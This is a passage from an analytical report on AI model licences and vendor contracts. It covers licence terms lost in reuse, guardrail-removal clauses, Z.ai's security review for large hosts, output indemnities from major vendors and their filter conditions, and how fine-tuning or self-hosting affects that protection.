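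Even a restriction in the licence has to reach the people who use the model later. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined what happens to licence terms when models are reused in software. They collected the licence labels of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the code for signs that it ran the model, to exclude programs that only mentioned one in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects, whose licences they compared with those of the models.

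In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. In most of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, such as Llama's, and the project used a permissive one. Only 0.4% of projects using models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that type.

The 35.5% counts conflicts under Jewitt and colleagues' own compatibility rules, not proven violations. When they applied two older sets of rules to the same links, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2%. Their rules require a project to pass on a machine-learning licence, while the older rules largely ignore such licences. The newer rules fit the Llama licence better, but they can be too strict for a program that contains no weights. If a developer publishes 200 lines of code under the MIT licence and the code downloads Llama when run, the MIT label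 may cover only those 200 lines. The person running the program still gets the weights under Meta's terms.

The study is better evidence about notice, because someone who sees an MIT label on the project has little reason to suspect that Meta forbids certain uses of the model inside it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a different sample, found that 4.2% of machine-learning licences were carried over from model to application. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped the label of StarCoder's restrictive licence. The follow-up covers only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, but the result is similar. It advises rights holders not to treat a restrictive licence as enforcement.

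### Who could find a breach and sue

A developer usually can't see what happens on a self-hosting company's machines. If the security company strips the safeguards from an NVIDIA model internally, NVIDIA will probably learn about it only from a former employee, a leaked file or the documents in a later lawsuit. Publicly shared models are easier to find. A modifier who uploads a stripped model to Hugging Face will often advertise that its refusals have been removed, and the developer can ask the site to remove the file, though other people may have copied it by then.

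A company may download and deploy a model that was originally released under NVIDIA's April 2025 licence but has since had its guardrail removed by someone else. That modifier lost its rights under the licence by removing the guardrail. The deploying company can argue that it bypassed nothing, since its copy came without a guardrail. NVIDIA could reply that the modifier no longer had any right to distribute the copy, which makes the deploying company's own permission doubtful. The licence does not settle the point, and the company may not know that it has a problem.

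Under the doctrine of privity, normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so neither a person injured by a model whose safeguards were removed nor the deploying company's customer can usually enforce the developer's licence. The injured person might still use the company's breach of the licence as evidence that it was careless, and the customer could have a claim if its own contract with the company contained a similar promise.

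The developer rarely has much reason to sue a user who breaches the clause. Litigation over a free model could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, would probably recover little, and might produce a ruling that copyright doesn't protect weights. The developer has more reason to sue if a third party has already sued it over the same model, because the breach helps it to blame the user and it may also be able to claim under the indemnity.

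The threat of losing the licence does little to deter a company that is unlikely to face such a lawsuit. Suppose removing a model's safeguards saves a business $50,000 a year in staff time, and switching to another model would cost $60,000. If there is a 1% chance each year that the developer discovers the breach and acts on it, the expected cost of switching is $600 a year. The business could also remove the safeguards from a model licensed under MIT or Apache 2.0 without breaching the licence.

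Larger companies have more to lose because they often promise customers that they hold all the necessary licences, and a buyer's lawyers may check those licences before an acquisition. Some smaller operators also took the NVIDIA clause seriously. In the Reddit post *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, __JockY__ welcomed the end of "rug-pull clauses". One post is thin evidence, and it doesn't show that anyone kept a safeguard because of the clause. But it suggests that these clauses mostly affect people who read licences and intend to follow them, and those people are probably not the main danger.

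### A security review for large hosts

The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has tried a different design. Z.ai writes in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws "developed faster than we expected". In a two-hour test, the model completed 105 exploitation tasks, and its predecessor completed 29. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners.

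The licence that came with the weights is close to the MIT licence, with one added condition, which Brand and Lambert quote in full. A company must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model "for any commercial purpose" if it or its affiliates run a "Model as a Service" business and the group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai may determine the scope and method of the review, within reason.

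*GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, explains that the definition of a Model as a Service business covers companies that give outsiders access to the model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. It exempts companies that build the model into particular features of a finished product and those that only pass requests to another host. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to models and earn far more than the $10 billion threshold, while a specialist host such as Fireworks probably earns less.

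Once the group meets the test, the condition covers any commercial purpose, not only hosting. A large cloud company that wanted GLM-5.3 only for its own accounts department would still need to pass the review. The English text does not define "affiliates", as Brand and Lambert point out, although Chinese law defines the corresponding Chinese term.

Reviewing companies before they use the model has clear advantages over a guardrail clause as a method of enforcement. Z.ai can identify the companies from their public accounts and price lists. A large host is also unlikely to advertise a model it has no right to sell, because it has a reputation to protect. One review could affect thousands of the host's customers.

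The weakness of the review requirement is that it leaves out most users, including criminals and companies with $5 billion in revenue. The licence doesn't forbid anyone to remove the model's safeguards, and the repository data for *GLM-5.3* (2026) list it as not "gated", which means that people can download it without approval. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, and by September 2 it had almost five times as many downloads as GLM-5.3, according to noze. The review may keep a few large hosts careful, but it can't protect the safeguards in copies that people run themselves. It also gives Z.ai, which sells access to its own models, some power over its biggest competitors.

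### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source does not allow a licence to discriminate against fields of endeavour. A licence that bans military use or the removal of safeguards therefore fails the definition. noze concludes that GLM-5.3 fails it too, because a permission that depends on Z.ai's discretion isn't open to everyone.

Supporters of the rule also have practical reasons. If every developer writes its own list, a company that combines five models has to reconcile five sets of bans, and a private company in another country decides what each ban means. Criminals have no reason to obey the bans, while vague terms can stop legitimate work. A researcher who removed a model's safeguards to measure how easily they come off would have lost the licence under NVIDIA's April 2025 text, although the result could help developers build better safeguards.

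*Current Model Cards* replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for researchers by showing which uses are acceptable. It argues that the bans can target specific high-risk uses and allow all others, and that companies that adapt models are sophisticated enough to understand them. It also warns that if developers don't regulate themselves, governments may impose heavier rules. The paper accepts that lawsuits will be difficult, so it would rely partly on other measures. For example, users could be required to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, and a site such as Hugging Face could remove models with a record of misuse.

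The reply works better for use bans than for guardrail clauses. A ban on making chemical weapons places no burden on an honest company, and it gives a website a clear reason to remove a model built for that purpose. A ban on weakening safeguards affects ordinary fine-tuning, and a company may breach it without knowing. NVIDIA's October 2025 wording partly solved this problem by accepting a replacement guardrail, and an explicit exception for safety research would have helped further. Websites also don't need a licence clause to remove models. Hugging Face can set its own rules for what it hosts, including models under MIT or Apache 2.0.

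## What AI vendors promise their business customers

A developer that releases weights under the MIT or Apache licence promises the user nothing. A company that rents a proprietary model, whose weights the developer keeps private, usually gets at least one valuable promise, called an output indemnity. If a third party claims that the model's output infringes its intellectual property, the vendor defends the customer and pays any judgment.

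By the end of 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, IBM, Adobe and Shutterstock had all introduced such protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Users of free versions generally don't get it. Five large vendors' current promises appear in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the published terms of Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services.

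| Vendor | Claims covered | Services covered | Cap on the indemnity | Conditions on the customer's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims over the service or its output | For output: the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | None | Use the relevant citation, filtering and safety features |
| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims over paid use, training data or output | Paid services under the commercial terms | None | Follow the terms and usage policy; no specific filter requirement |
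| Google Cloud | Intellectual property claims over training data or output | For output: listed services, including Gemini, Imagen and Veo | Depends on whether the general cap of about 12 months' fees applies | Use Google's citations, filters and other tools for responsible use; stop using output after a rights holder complains |
| Microsoft | Intellectual property claims over output | Copilots and eligible Azure OpenAI models | Depends on the customer's licensing agreement | Leave safety systems on; add listed safeguards if the systems are configurable |
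| AWS | Intellectual property claims over output | Listed Amazon services, including the Nova and Titan models | None | Enable the available filters, follow instructions and keep records |

A company that pays $20,000 a year for a model could face a $2 million claim from a publisher, and an indemnity capped at one year's fees would cover only 1% of it. Anthropic's terms and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement both cap most other liability at the previous twelve months' fees but exempt the indemnities. OpenAI also agreed not to reduce the output indemnity materially without the customer's written consent. Google Cloud has a similar general cap, according to ConductAtlas, so its customers should check whether it applies to the indemnity.

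All five vendors exclude trademark claims over a customer's use of output in trade. If a shop asks a model for a logo and gets one that resembles a competitor's, the vendor won't cover the competitor's trademark claim. The vendors also refuse to cover a customer that knew, or should have known, that it was infringing. Anthropic excludes claims that the customer used a patented invention described in the output, which could matter to a chemical company that asks for a manufacturing process.

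Coverage also depends on the service. OpenAI's output indemnity covers its "Enterprise" customers, but not those on the cheaper ChatGPT Business plan, and it excludes test versions and a feature that creates synthetic voices. Google's covers only use that the customer pays for without free credits, according to the clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Vendors also change their lists of covered services. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded AWS adding its DevOps Agent and Security Agent in August. Modified, combined and third-party models raise further problems.

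In return, the customer has to report the claim promptly and let the vendor choose the lawyers and the strategy. AWS needs the customer's consent to settle, though the customer can't withhold it unreasonably. An Anthropic customer can reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing.

Indemnities for training data probably protect customers less than they appear to, because lawsuits over training data generally target developers, as Cooley observed. Google Cloud advertises separate indemnities for training data and output, and Anthropic expressly includes training data in its indemnity.

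### Injury, discrimination and wrong advice

None of the five indemnities covers bodily injury, discrimination or inaccurate advice. If the software company whose maintenance assistant gave the wrong boiler setting had built the assistant on a hosted proprietary model, the model vendor would owe it nothing for the burned driver's $300,000 claim, because the claim doesn't involve intellectual property. The vendor would also owe an employer nothing if a hosted model screened out older job applicants and they sued the employer.

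The software company may even have to protect the vendor. Microsoft warns that its online services are not designed for any use in which a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. Boiler settings are clearly such a use. A customer that uses the services this way anyway must defend Microsoft against the resulting claims and pay its damages and legal fees without limit, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. Under the *Rossmoor* rule, a Llama user might escape paying for Meta's own negligence because Meta's indemnity doesn't mention it. Microsoft's indemnity does mention negligence, so a customer would find that argument much harder to make.

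OpenAI's May 2025 agreement reaches a similar result by requiring the customer to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to any application the customer builds. The liability cap doesn't apply to this indemnity. AWS customers must cover claims concerning their use of its services, according to the terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Customer indemnifies AWS for third-party claims from use*. As of August 2026, ConductAtlas counted such clauses in the published terms of 224 of 343 platforms (65%), though large customers often negotiate different terms. Anthropic requires customers to cover only claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks its usage policy or certain other rules. The software company would therefore owe Anthropic nothing if it had followed those rules and the driver's claim did not concern its inputs.

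Vendors also accept little responsibility for losses that wrong answers cause the customer itself. Anthropic disclaims any promise that output is accurate, and requires customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI promises that its services will materially match their documentation, which probably doesn't help a customer who gets one bad answer. OpenAI also makes customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. If an agent on a $60,000-a-year account ordered $400,000 of the wrong parts, the customer would normally recover at most $60,000, even if it could prove that OpenAI broke the contract.

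Customers get slightly more protection for data breaches. If OpenAI fails to follow its own security measures, the customer can claim indirect losses such as lost profits, which the agreement otherwise excludes. But its liability is still capped at twelve months' fees unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully.

A company that leaves a hosted proprietary model for downloaded weights therefore gives up little more than the vendor's promise to defend it against copyright claims. It may also no longer have to indemnify the vendor. If it moves from OpenAI's API to an MIT-licensed model on its own machines, it owes no indemnity to OpenAI for claims over its new application, or to the new model's developer. If it chooses Llama, it owes an indemnity to Meta instead. If it runs the model on servers rented from AWS, its indemnity to AWS may still apply, because it is still using an AWS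 service.

### Conditions that keep filters on

The four vendors other than Anthropic explicitly make the output indemnity depend on customers using safety features, and Microsoft's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI withdraws the indemnity if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. AWS withdraws it from customers that interfere with available filters or fail to enable them. Under the clause reproduced by Law Insider, Google withdraws it from customers that disregard, disable or get around the source citations, filters and other tools it provides for using output responsibly.

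Microsoft's first condition is that the customer must not have disabled or evaded the product's safety systems. Customers of configurable products must also follow Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. For a writing assistant built on the Azure OpenAI Service, these are the main steps:

- Add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each user's request) directing the model not to infringe copyright.
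- Test the assistant for copied material, fix any significant problem and keep a report of the results.
- Set the protected-text filter, which detects known text, to block what it finds.
- Set the filter against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, to block them.

The rules for code are a little looser. The customer can have the filter label matching code and leave the code in place, provided the customer follows any licence the label cites. Some customers run filters asynchronously, so users can see an answer before the check is complete. Microsoft doesn't cover text that the filter later flags as protected.

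When a customer asks Microsoft to defend it, the customer has to prove that it took these steps. The default settings are not enough. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* explains that the jailbreak and protected-material filters are on by default and that customers can turn them off. A company that never opened the settings page would have the filters running but no test report, so it could lose its coverage. Microsoft reworded the condition in August 2026, and SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reads the new text as applying wherever the controls are configurable, whether or not the customer changes them. Customers using Copilots with fixed safety systems don't have to take extra steps. Microsoft generally gives customers six months to adopt a new requirement for an existing service, so they have to keep checking the page for changes.

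The vendors differ on whether the missing safeguard must be related to the claim. Suppose a publisher of crime fiction gets Microsoft's approval to turn off the violence filter in its writing assistant. A novelist then sues over a copied description of a garden. Read literally, Microsoft's first condition ends the cover, because the publisher disabled a content filter while producing the text. The publisher could reply that Microsoft approved the change and that the violence filter isn't among the required mitigations. That argument seems reasonable, but it might fail.

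The publisher would be in a stronger position under OpenAI's terms, because only "relevant" features count. AWS's terms lack that qualification and also require customers to enable all available filters. Anthropic's indemnity clause has no filter condition, and a customer's breach of the agreement removes cover only to the extent that the claim arises from that breach.

### How the condition rewards the customer

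Suppose a marketing agency runs a writing assistant with a protected-text filter. The filter sometimes blocks legitimate text, which costs the agency $20,000 a year in staff time. The chance of a copyright suit is 1% a year with the filter on and 2% with it off, and a suit costs $1.5 million, including legal fees.

| Indemnity | Agency's expected legal cost, filter on | Agency's expected legal cost, filter off | Saving from the filter |
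|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Unconditional | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only if the filter is on | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

If the agency looks only at expected cost, it turns the filter off in the first two cases, because the filter costs more than it saves. An unconditional indemnity is the worst of the three for safety, since the agency gains nothing by being careful. With the conditional indemnity, the agency keeps the filter and is $10,000 better off.

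Let *p* be the yearly chance of a suit with the filter on, *q* the chance with it off, and *L* the cost of a suit. Without an indemnity, the filter saves the company (*q* − *p*) × *L*. The condition raises the saving to *q* × *L*, because the vendor also takes over the risk that remains with the filter on. That remaining risk, *p* × *L*, is $15,000 a year here, which is roughly what the agency gives up by switching to downloaded weights with an equally good filter of its own.

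The agency responds this way only if it knows about the condition and expects the vendor to pay, and a busy product team may never have read the terms. The reward is also limited to intellectual property. None of the vendors covers injury, so a filter that blocks dangerous drug advice doesn't give the customer protection against a patient's claim. Microsoft's jailbreak filter is a partial exception. Customers have to keep it on to qualify for copyright protection, but it can also stop people from tricking the model into giving other harmful answers.

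### Contracts for software with AI inside

Many companies get AI models through the recruitment, accounting or customer service software they buy, so they never deal with a model vendor. The software company may have an output indemnity from its own supplier, but it doesn't have to pass that protection on to its customers. IPsoft, which sells automation software, excludes claims that output infringes from its indemnity and does not guarantee that output is accurate.

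Large buyers negotiate, usually starting from a general cap on liability, often one year's fees. They then ask for a higher cap, sometimes called a super-cap, on a few risks that could cost far more than the fees, and for no cap on a few others, typically intellectual property indemnities and deliberate wrongdoing.

Suppose an employer pays $200,000 a year for software that ranks job applicants. The contract has a general cap of $200,000 and a higher cap of $1 million for data breaches and discrimination claims. Rejected applicants sue, and the case costs the employer $700,000. If the software company has agreed to indemnify the employer against discrimination claims, the employer recovers the full $700,000 under the higher cap. Under the general cap, it would have recovered only $200,000 and borne the other $500,000 itself.

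A higher cap helps the employer only if the contract also contains a promise it can claim under. Without the indemnity, it would have to show that the software company broke some other term, and a disclaimer of accuracy makes that difficult. It also matters whether each claim has its own cap. If a data breach in the same year costs another $600,000, the employer's losses total $1.3 million, but it recovers only $1 million if the two claims share one cap. The parties should also settle whether legal fees count towards the cap.

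Companies normally keep signed contracts confidential, so there is little public evidence of what buyers actually obtain. One exception is a contract filed by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. CoreWeave agreed to indemnify the customer against third-party claims over security incidents, infringement and privacy violations, unless the customer or its users caused the security incident. This is much broader than an output indemnity, but it covers matters that a computing company largely controls. A single contract is also weak evidence of what a typical buyer of AI software gets.

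Buyers' demands are easier to find. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, provides model clauses for companies buying AI, with weaker fallback versions that a vendor might accept. Several of the nine lawyers who wrote it work for large buyers, including Caterpillar and Capital One. The clauses are opening positions in a negotiation, so they are not evidence of market practice.

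The toolkit separates infringement from other harm. One section covers infringement connected to training data and provides for a warranty, an indemnity and other remedies. Another covers liability for using the output, with separate clauses for losses between the two parties, claims by third parties, and liability under statutes and regulations, where most discrimination claims would belong. The toolkit's definition of "losses" also includes fines and penalties, which a contract can't always shift to the other party.

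This separation makes sense for both sides. Whether a model copies a novel depends heavily on its training data, while a defamatory or dangerous answer also depends on the user's request, the customer's instructions and the filters around the model. A software company might therefore accept unlimited liability for infringement but cover harmful content only up to the higher cap, and only if the customer used the product as documented and left its filters on. Those conditions would extend the reward in the agency example to safeguards against other kinds of harm.

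The toolkit also includes a template for performance targets, covering accuracy, the rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and the rate of refusals. The remedies for missing these targets include service credits, which are discounts on the fee. Credits encourage the vendor to maintain quality, but they don't cover a substantial loss. If the employer's contract gave a 10% credit for a month of missed targets, the employer would receive about $1,700.

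Another sample clause concerns disclosure of the base model under the vendor's product and whether the vendor has sufficient rights to it. This could matter a great deal when the base model is open-weight. The vendor then has only a licence from the model's developer, so any indemnity it gives the buyer depends on its own money and insurance.

### Why the promises are narrow

Vendors can argue that they don't know how customers will use a general-purpose model. A paragraph about lethal doses that is harmless in a detective novel could kill someone on a hospital ward, yet the vendor charges the same few cents for either use. Microsoft makes a version of this argument in its warning on high-risk uses, which tells customers to consider whether their "specific use of these technologies is safe". Copyright risk is easier for a vendor to accept because the vendor chose the training data, can filter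 for known text and can spread the cost of a few lawsuits over thousands of customers. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to extend its copyright promise to the Azure OpenAI Service, as customers were concerned about infringement.

Buyers reply that they can't inspect what they are buying. Bridge and colleagues make training data the vendor's responsibility because the customer has "no visibility into or control over its composition", apart from what the vendor discloses. The same argument applies to other faults in a hosted model, since only the vendor can retrain it, and one repair protects every customer. A vendor that pays for none of the injuries has less financial reason to make that repair, although it could still lose customers or be sued by the people who were hurt.

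The buyers' reply is convincing when the fault appears in ordinary use of the unmodified service. If a model's answers advise every retailer's customers to mix bleach with acid, the vendor is much better placed than thousands of retailers to discover the problem. The reply is less convincing when a hospital uses a general chatbot to set doses after the vendor has warned against medical use. Contracts could make the vendor liable for faults that anyone can reproduce in a documented use, and the customer liable for harm from uses the vendor warned against. Microsoft's high-risk clause makes the customer pay in both cases. Competition may eventually lead vendors to make broader promises, because an indemnity is one of the few things they can sell that a free download doesn't include.

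## How modification and self-hosting end vendor protection

An output indemnity covers a particular service as the vendor supplies it. A company that changes the model, connects it to other software or switches to running the weights on its own machines can lose part or all of that cover. Vendors rarely define "modification", and they disagree about how much it should affect cover.

### What vendors treat as a modification

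AWS's wording is among the broadest. It excludes a claim if the customer has "fine-tuned, refined, customized, or otherwise modified" the service and the infringement "would not have occurred but for" the change. Nearly any change counts as a modification, but the exclusion applies only if that change caused the infringement.

Anthropic's exclusion also depends on what caused the claim. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains Anthropic's terms for customers of Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models from many developers. The terms exclude a claim "to the extent" that it arises from the customer's modifications to the service or its output. OpenAI does not exclude fine-tuned models as such. It withdraws cover if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files to generate the disputed output, which implies that a customer with the necessary rights stays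 covered.

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant that writes letters to policyholders about medical claims, and a health publisher sues because one letter contains two paragraphs from the publisher's handbook. Whether a vendor pays depends on what the insurer did to the assistant.

### Prompts and document retrieval

The insurer starts by writing a system prompt that tells the model to be brief and polite, which leaves the weights unchanged. "Customized" could just about describe this, but AWS has a separate exclusion for inputs, which applies only if they infringe someone's rights. (ConductAtlas' *Generative AI indemnification exclusions* found that exclusion still in place in October 2026.) Microsoft requires a system prompt as a condition of cover for some products. An ordinary prompt should therefore be safe, but not one into which an employee has pasted a chapter of the handbook.

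OpenAI's terms leave it unclear whether the indemnity for Enterprise customers covers GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users customise with instructions and files. A GPT's builder is "solely responsible" for those instructions and for any output based on them, but the indemnity has no matching exclusion. A customer could argue that being responsible for a GPT doesn't cancel OpenAI's promise to defend the customer. OpenAI could equally argue that the GPT rule would be pointless if the indemnity still applied.

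Next, the insurer adds document retrieval. A search program finds relevant passages in the insurer's files and inserts them into the request, so the model can use them in its answer. The weights still don't change. If the files include an unlicensed copy of the handbook and the model repeats it, all three vendors can refuse to pay because the insurer supplied the infringing text.

Liability is harder to assign when an insurer's letter copies a passage from the model's training data while the retrieval system is running. AWS and Anthropic should both pay, because the insurer's files had nothing to do with the copying. OpenAI might refuse, since it excludes output "modified, transformed, or used in combination with products or services" from other suppliers. ConductAtlas' *API and Enterprise IP Indemnification Carve-Outs* warns that this exclusion could cover document retrieval and systems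 that use several vendors.

The insurer can reasonably answer that OpenAI's exclusion concerns what happens to the output, and retrieval happens before there is any output. The wider reading would also remove most of the protection API customers pay for, because they use the API to put answers into their own products, where nearly every answer is combined with something OpenAI didn't provide. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning, but a customer with a large contract should get that meaning in writing first.

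### Fine-tuning on the vendor's platform

The insurer now fine-tunes the hosted model on its old claim letters. Under AWS's terms, the dispute becomes about whether the fine-tuning caused the output at issue. The insurer could test this by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same request many times and comparing their outputs.

Suppose the original model reproduces the handbook in 3 out of 1,000 attempts and the fine-tuned one does so in 12. Roughly 9 of the 12 copies, or 75%, would not have appeared without the fine-tuning, so a court applying a more-likely-than-not standard would probably let AWS refuse the claim. If the original model had produced 8 copies, only about a third of the 12 would be due to the fine-tuning, so the insurer should win.

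AWS requires customers to keep enough records to assess whether they qualify. The insurer should therefore run this test before launch and save the results, because the vendor may have retired the original model by the time a publisher sues.

The but-for test can be harsh on the insurer. Its letters may never have quoted the handbook, and the fine-tuning may only have made the model more likely to repeat text from Amazon's training data. The insurer would still lose its cover because the copying would not have occurred without the fine-tuning, even though Amazon chose the infringing material. Anthropic's "to the extent" wording allows a fairer outcome, since an arbitrator could divide the cost between the two causes.

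AWS's indemnity covers some custom models. Its list of indemnified services includes models made with Nova Forge, a service for building custom versions of Amazon's Nova models. The list omits a customisation agent in SageMaker, another AWS product for building models, although AWS counts that agent among its AI services. Customers doing similar work with different AWS tools could therefore have different claims to protection.

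It is less certain whether Google Cloud's indemnity covers models that customers have modified. Its *Service Specific Terms* define a "Modified Google Model" as one of Google's closed models that a customer has changed with its own data, for example by fine-tuning or distilling it (training a model on another model's answers). The term replaced "Fine-Tuned Google Model" in May 2026, according to Google Cloud's change log. Google Cloud's April 2026 list of indemnified services covers its model API when used with "generally available versions" of Gemini and four other model families. A version that an insurer has fine-tuned, and that only the insurer may use, isn't generally available in the ordinary sense. Google might reply that the phrase was only meant to exclude test versions, which would help the customer, but this isn't clear from the list.

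Microsoft's copyright commitment requires customers who fine-tune a model to have sufficient rights in any data they used to customise it. This condition would make little sense if customising the model ended the cover.

### Moving to downloaded weights

If the insurer switches from the hosted service to an open-weight model on its own servers, the vendor's indemnity won't cover that model, because it applies only to the vendor's own services. The insurer can't move the old model to its servers either, because AWS forbids customers to extract the weights of its AI services.

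Some vendors let customers install software on their own machines, but on narrow terms. OpenAI's customers may use such software only with OpenAI's services, may not modify it and must delete it when the contract ends. Google lets customers export some modified models, which it licenses as "Software". Under Google Cloud's general terms, "Software does not constitute Services", so an indemnity for services probably stops covering a model once the customer exports it.

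Google indemnifies customers for a category called Premium Software. The indemnity excludes allegations to the extent they arise from modifications "not made by Google" or from versions Google no longer supports. A company exporting a model should check whether Google classes it as Premium Software, because otherwise the indemnity doesn't apply.

If the insurer has chosen a model under an MIT or Apache license, it has no indemnity from the developer to lose. The remaining changes matter only if it has bought protection from somebody. This section assumes that it has, and that the seller uses Google's exclusions for Premium Software.

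Compression is the mildest change. It rounds each weight to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Almost every number in the file changes, so this is literally a modification, but it adds no new text to the model. The publisher's complaint about copied paragraphs would rarely "arise from" the rounding, so the cover should still apply unless the contract is stricter and covers only unaltered files. The insurer can avoid the argument by using a version that the seller compressed.

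Fine-tuning a self-hosted model raises the same question of cause as fine-tuning on a platform, but here only the insurer has the records. The fine-tuned version can also fall out of support. Google maintains the current release of its Premium Software and the two before it, so if the insurer fine-tunes release 1, its copy loses support when release 4 appears. The insurer must then repeat the fine-tuning on a newer release or risk losing the indemnity.

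Merging combines two models of the same design, often by averaging their corresponding weights. If the insurer merges its covered model with one from a third party, every weight in the result comes partly from each. It is then hard to tell which original model produced a copied sentence, so a "to the extent" clause is very hard to apply. The insurer could test both originals separately, as in the fine-tuning example, but a merged model can do things that neither original did. The seller would therefore have a strong argument for paying nothing.

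In the last case, the original model keeps declining to discuss overdoses, so the insurer downloads a copy from which a stranger has removed the refusals. AWS's exclusion applies if "you" modified the service, and Anthropic's requires the customer to have made the change, but the insurer changed nothing. Google's wording is stricter because it excludes changes by anyone except Google. The insurer may have a more basic problem, since the seller promised to cover the file it supplied and this is a different file.

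If the insurer removed the refusals itself, it matters whether the removal caused the claim. Removing a refusal to reproduce books is plainly connected with copied text, but removing a refusal to discuss overdoses may not be. The insurer would be worse off on a hosted service, because several vendors withdraw cover from customers who disable safety features, whether or not that caused the claim.

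### Edited output and combinations

| Situation | AWS | OpenAI | Anthropic, on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer changed the model | Excluded if the infringement would not have occurred otherwise | Excluded if the customer lacked rights to its fine-tuning files | Excluded to the extent that the claim arises from the change |
| Customer edited the output | No separate exclusion | Excluded | Excluded to the extent that the claim arises from the edit |
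| Customer combined it with other products | No separate exclusion for output claims | Excluded | Excluded to the extent that the claim arises from the combination |
| Another company supplied the model or content | Not an indemnified service | Excluded | Anthropic is not responsible for third-party features |

Under the exclusion for edited output, customers can lose protection by following OpenAI's own advice. OpenAI tells customers of its healthcare and financial products to check the output and use their own professional judgment. An employee who does this and corrects a generated letter has "modified" it. If the exclusion is read literally, OpenAI then owes nothing for the copied paragraphs, even if the employee only corrected a date. Anthropic would still have to pay, because the claim doesn't arise from the correction.

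The AWS (2026) customer agreement also has a combination exclusion, but it applies only to an older, more general promise to defend customers if the AWS services themselves infringe. That promise doesn't cover infringement by combinations of the services with any other product, data or method. Because the exclusion is limited to that promise, it shouldn't reduce the separate indemnity for AI output.

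A vendor that tested its model for copied text can't vouch for a version it has never seen, and an unlimited promise would make it pay for whatever data the customer added. These reasons justify excluding only the harm that the customer's change caused. OpenAI's exclusion for modified output is broader than necessary, since AWS and Anthropic protect themselves with narrower clauses.

### Open models in a cloud company's catalogue

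A company that rents an open-weight model through Amazon Bedrock generally doesn't get Amazon's usual protection, although it could reasonably assume that it does.

AWS supplies other companies' models as "Third-Party Content", and its customer agreement provides that "Services do not include Third-Party Content". AWS also disclaims all warranties for this content. Its list of indemnified services contains only Amazon's own models and products. A newer list, which ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026, still had no third-party models.

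Whether a Bedrock customer gets an output indemnity depends on who made the model. Anthropic itself sells its Claude models on Bedrock, so the customer gets Anthropic's indemnity instead of AWS's. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models directly, but still classes them as Third-Party Content and refers customers to the model's own licence on Hugging Face, which is Apache 2.0 for most Qwen models. The customer pays AWS for every token but gets no output indemnity from AWS or Alibaba.

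The customer may also have to protect AWS. Under the AWS terms, output belongs to the customer's own content, and the customer must defend AWS if anyone alleges that this content infringes. If the health publisher sued both companies over a letter written by Qwen, the insurer would pay for its own defence and probably for Amazon's. The usual cap of twelve months' fees doesn't apply to these payments. (For Amazon's own models, the output indemnity presumably takes priority, because the service terms override the general agreement.)

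Renting a bare server instead has a similar result. Anything a customer uploads for hosting also counts as its content, which would include downloaded weights. A novelist who claimed that the weights themselves contain an illegal copy of a book could sue AWS for storing them, and AWS could then require the insurer to take over the defence. The insurer could not pass the cost to anyone if the weights came under the MIT licence.

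Google Cloud's definitions lead to much the same position. They define a "Google Pre-Trained Model" as one that Google trained and that is "not released as an open model", which excludes Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Models with their own licence terms are "Separate Offerings", and the April list of indemnified services included neither Gemma nor any other company's model. Google also gives no indemnity for its test versions and limits its liability for them to $25,000 at most.

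Microsoft's copyright commitment covers its Copilots and eligible Azure OpenAI models. Azure's catalogue also offers open-weight models from many developers, some sold directly by Microsoft. Buying one of those models from Microsoft doesn't by itself make it eligible, so the customer has to check the product terms for the exact model. AWS, for example, sells Qwen on Bedrock but gives no output indemnity for it.

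### Buying protection for open weights

Some companies sell protection for open-weight models. A buyer needs to know whether that protection still applies if the buyer fine-tunes the model or runs it on its own machines.

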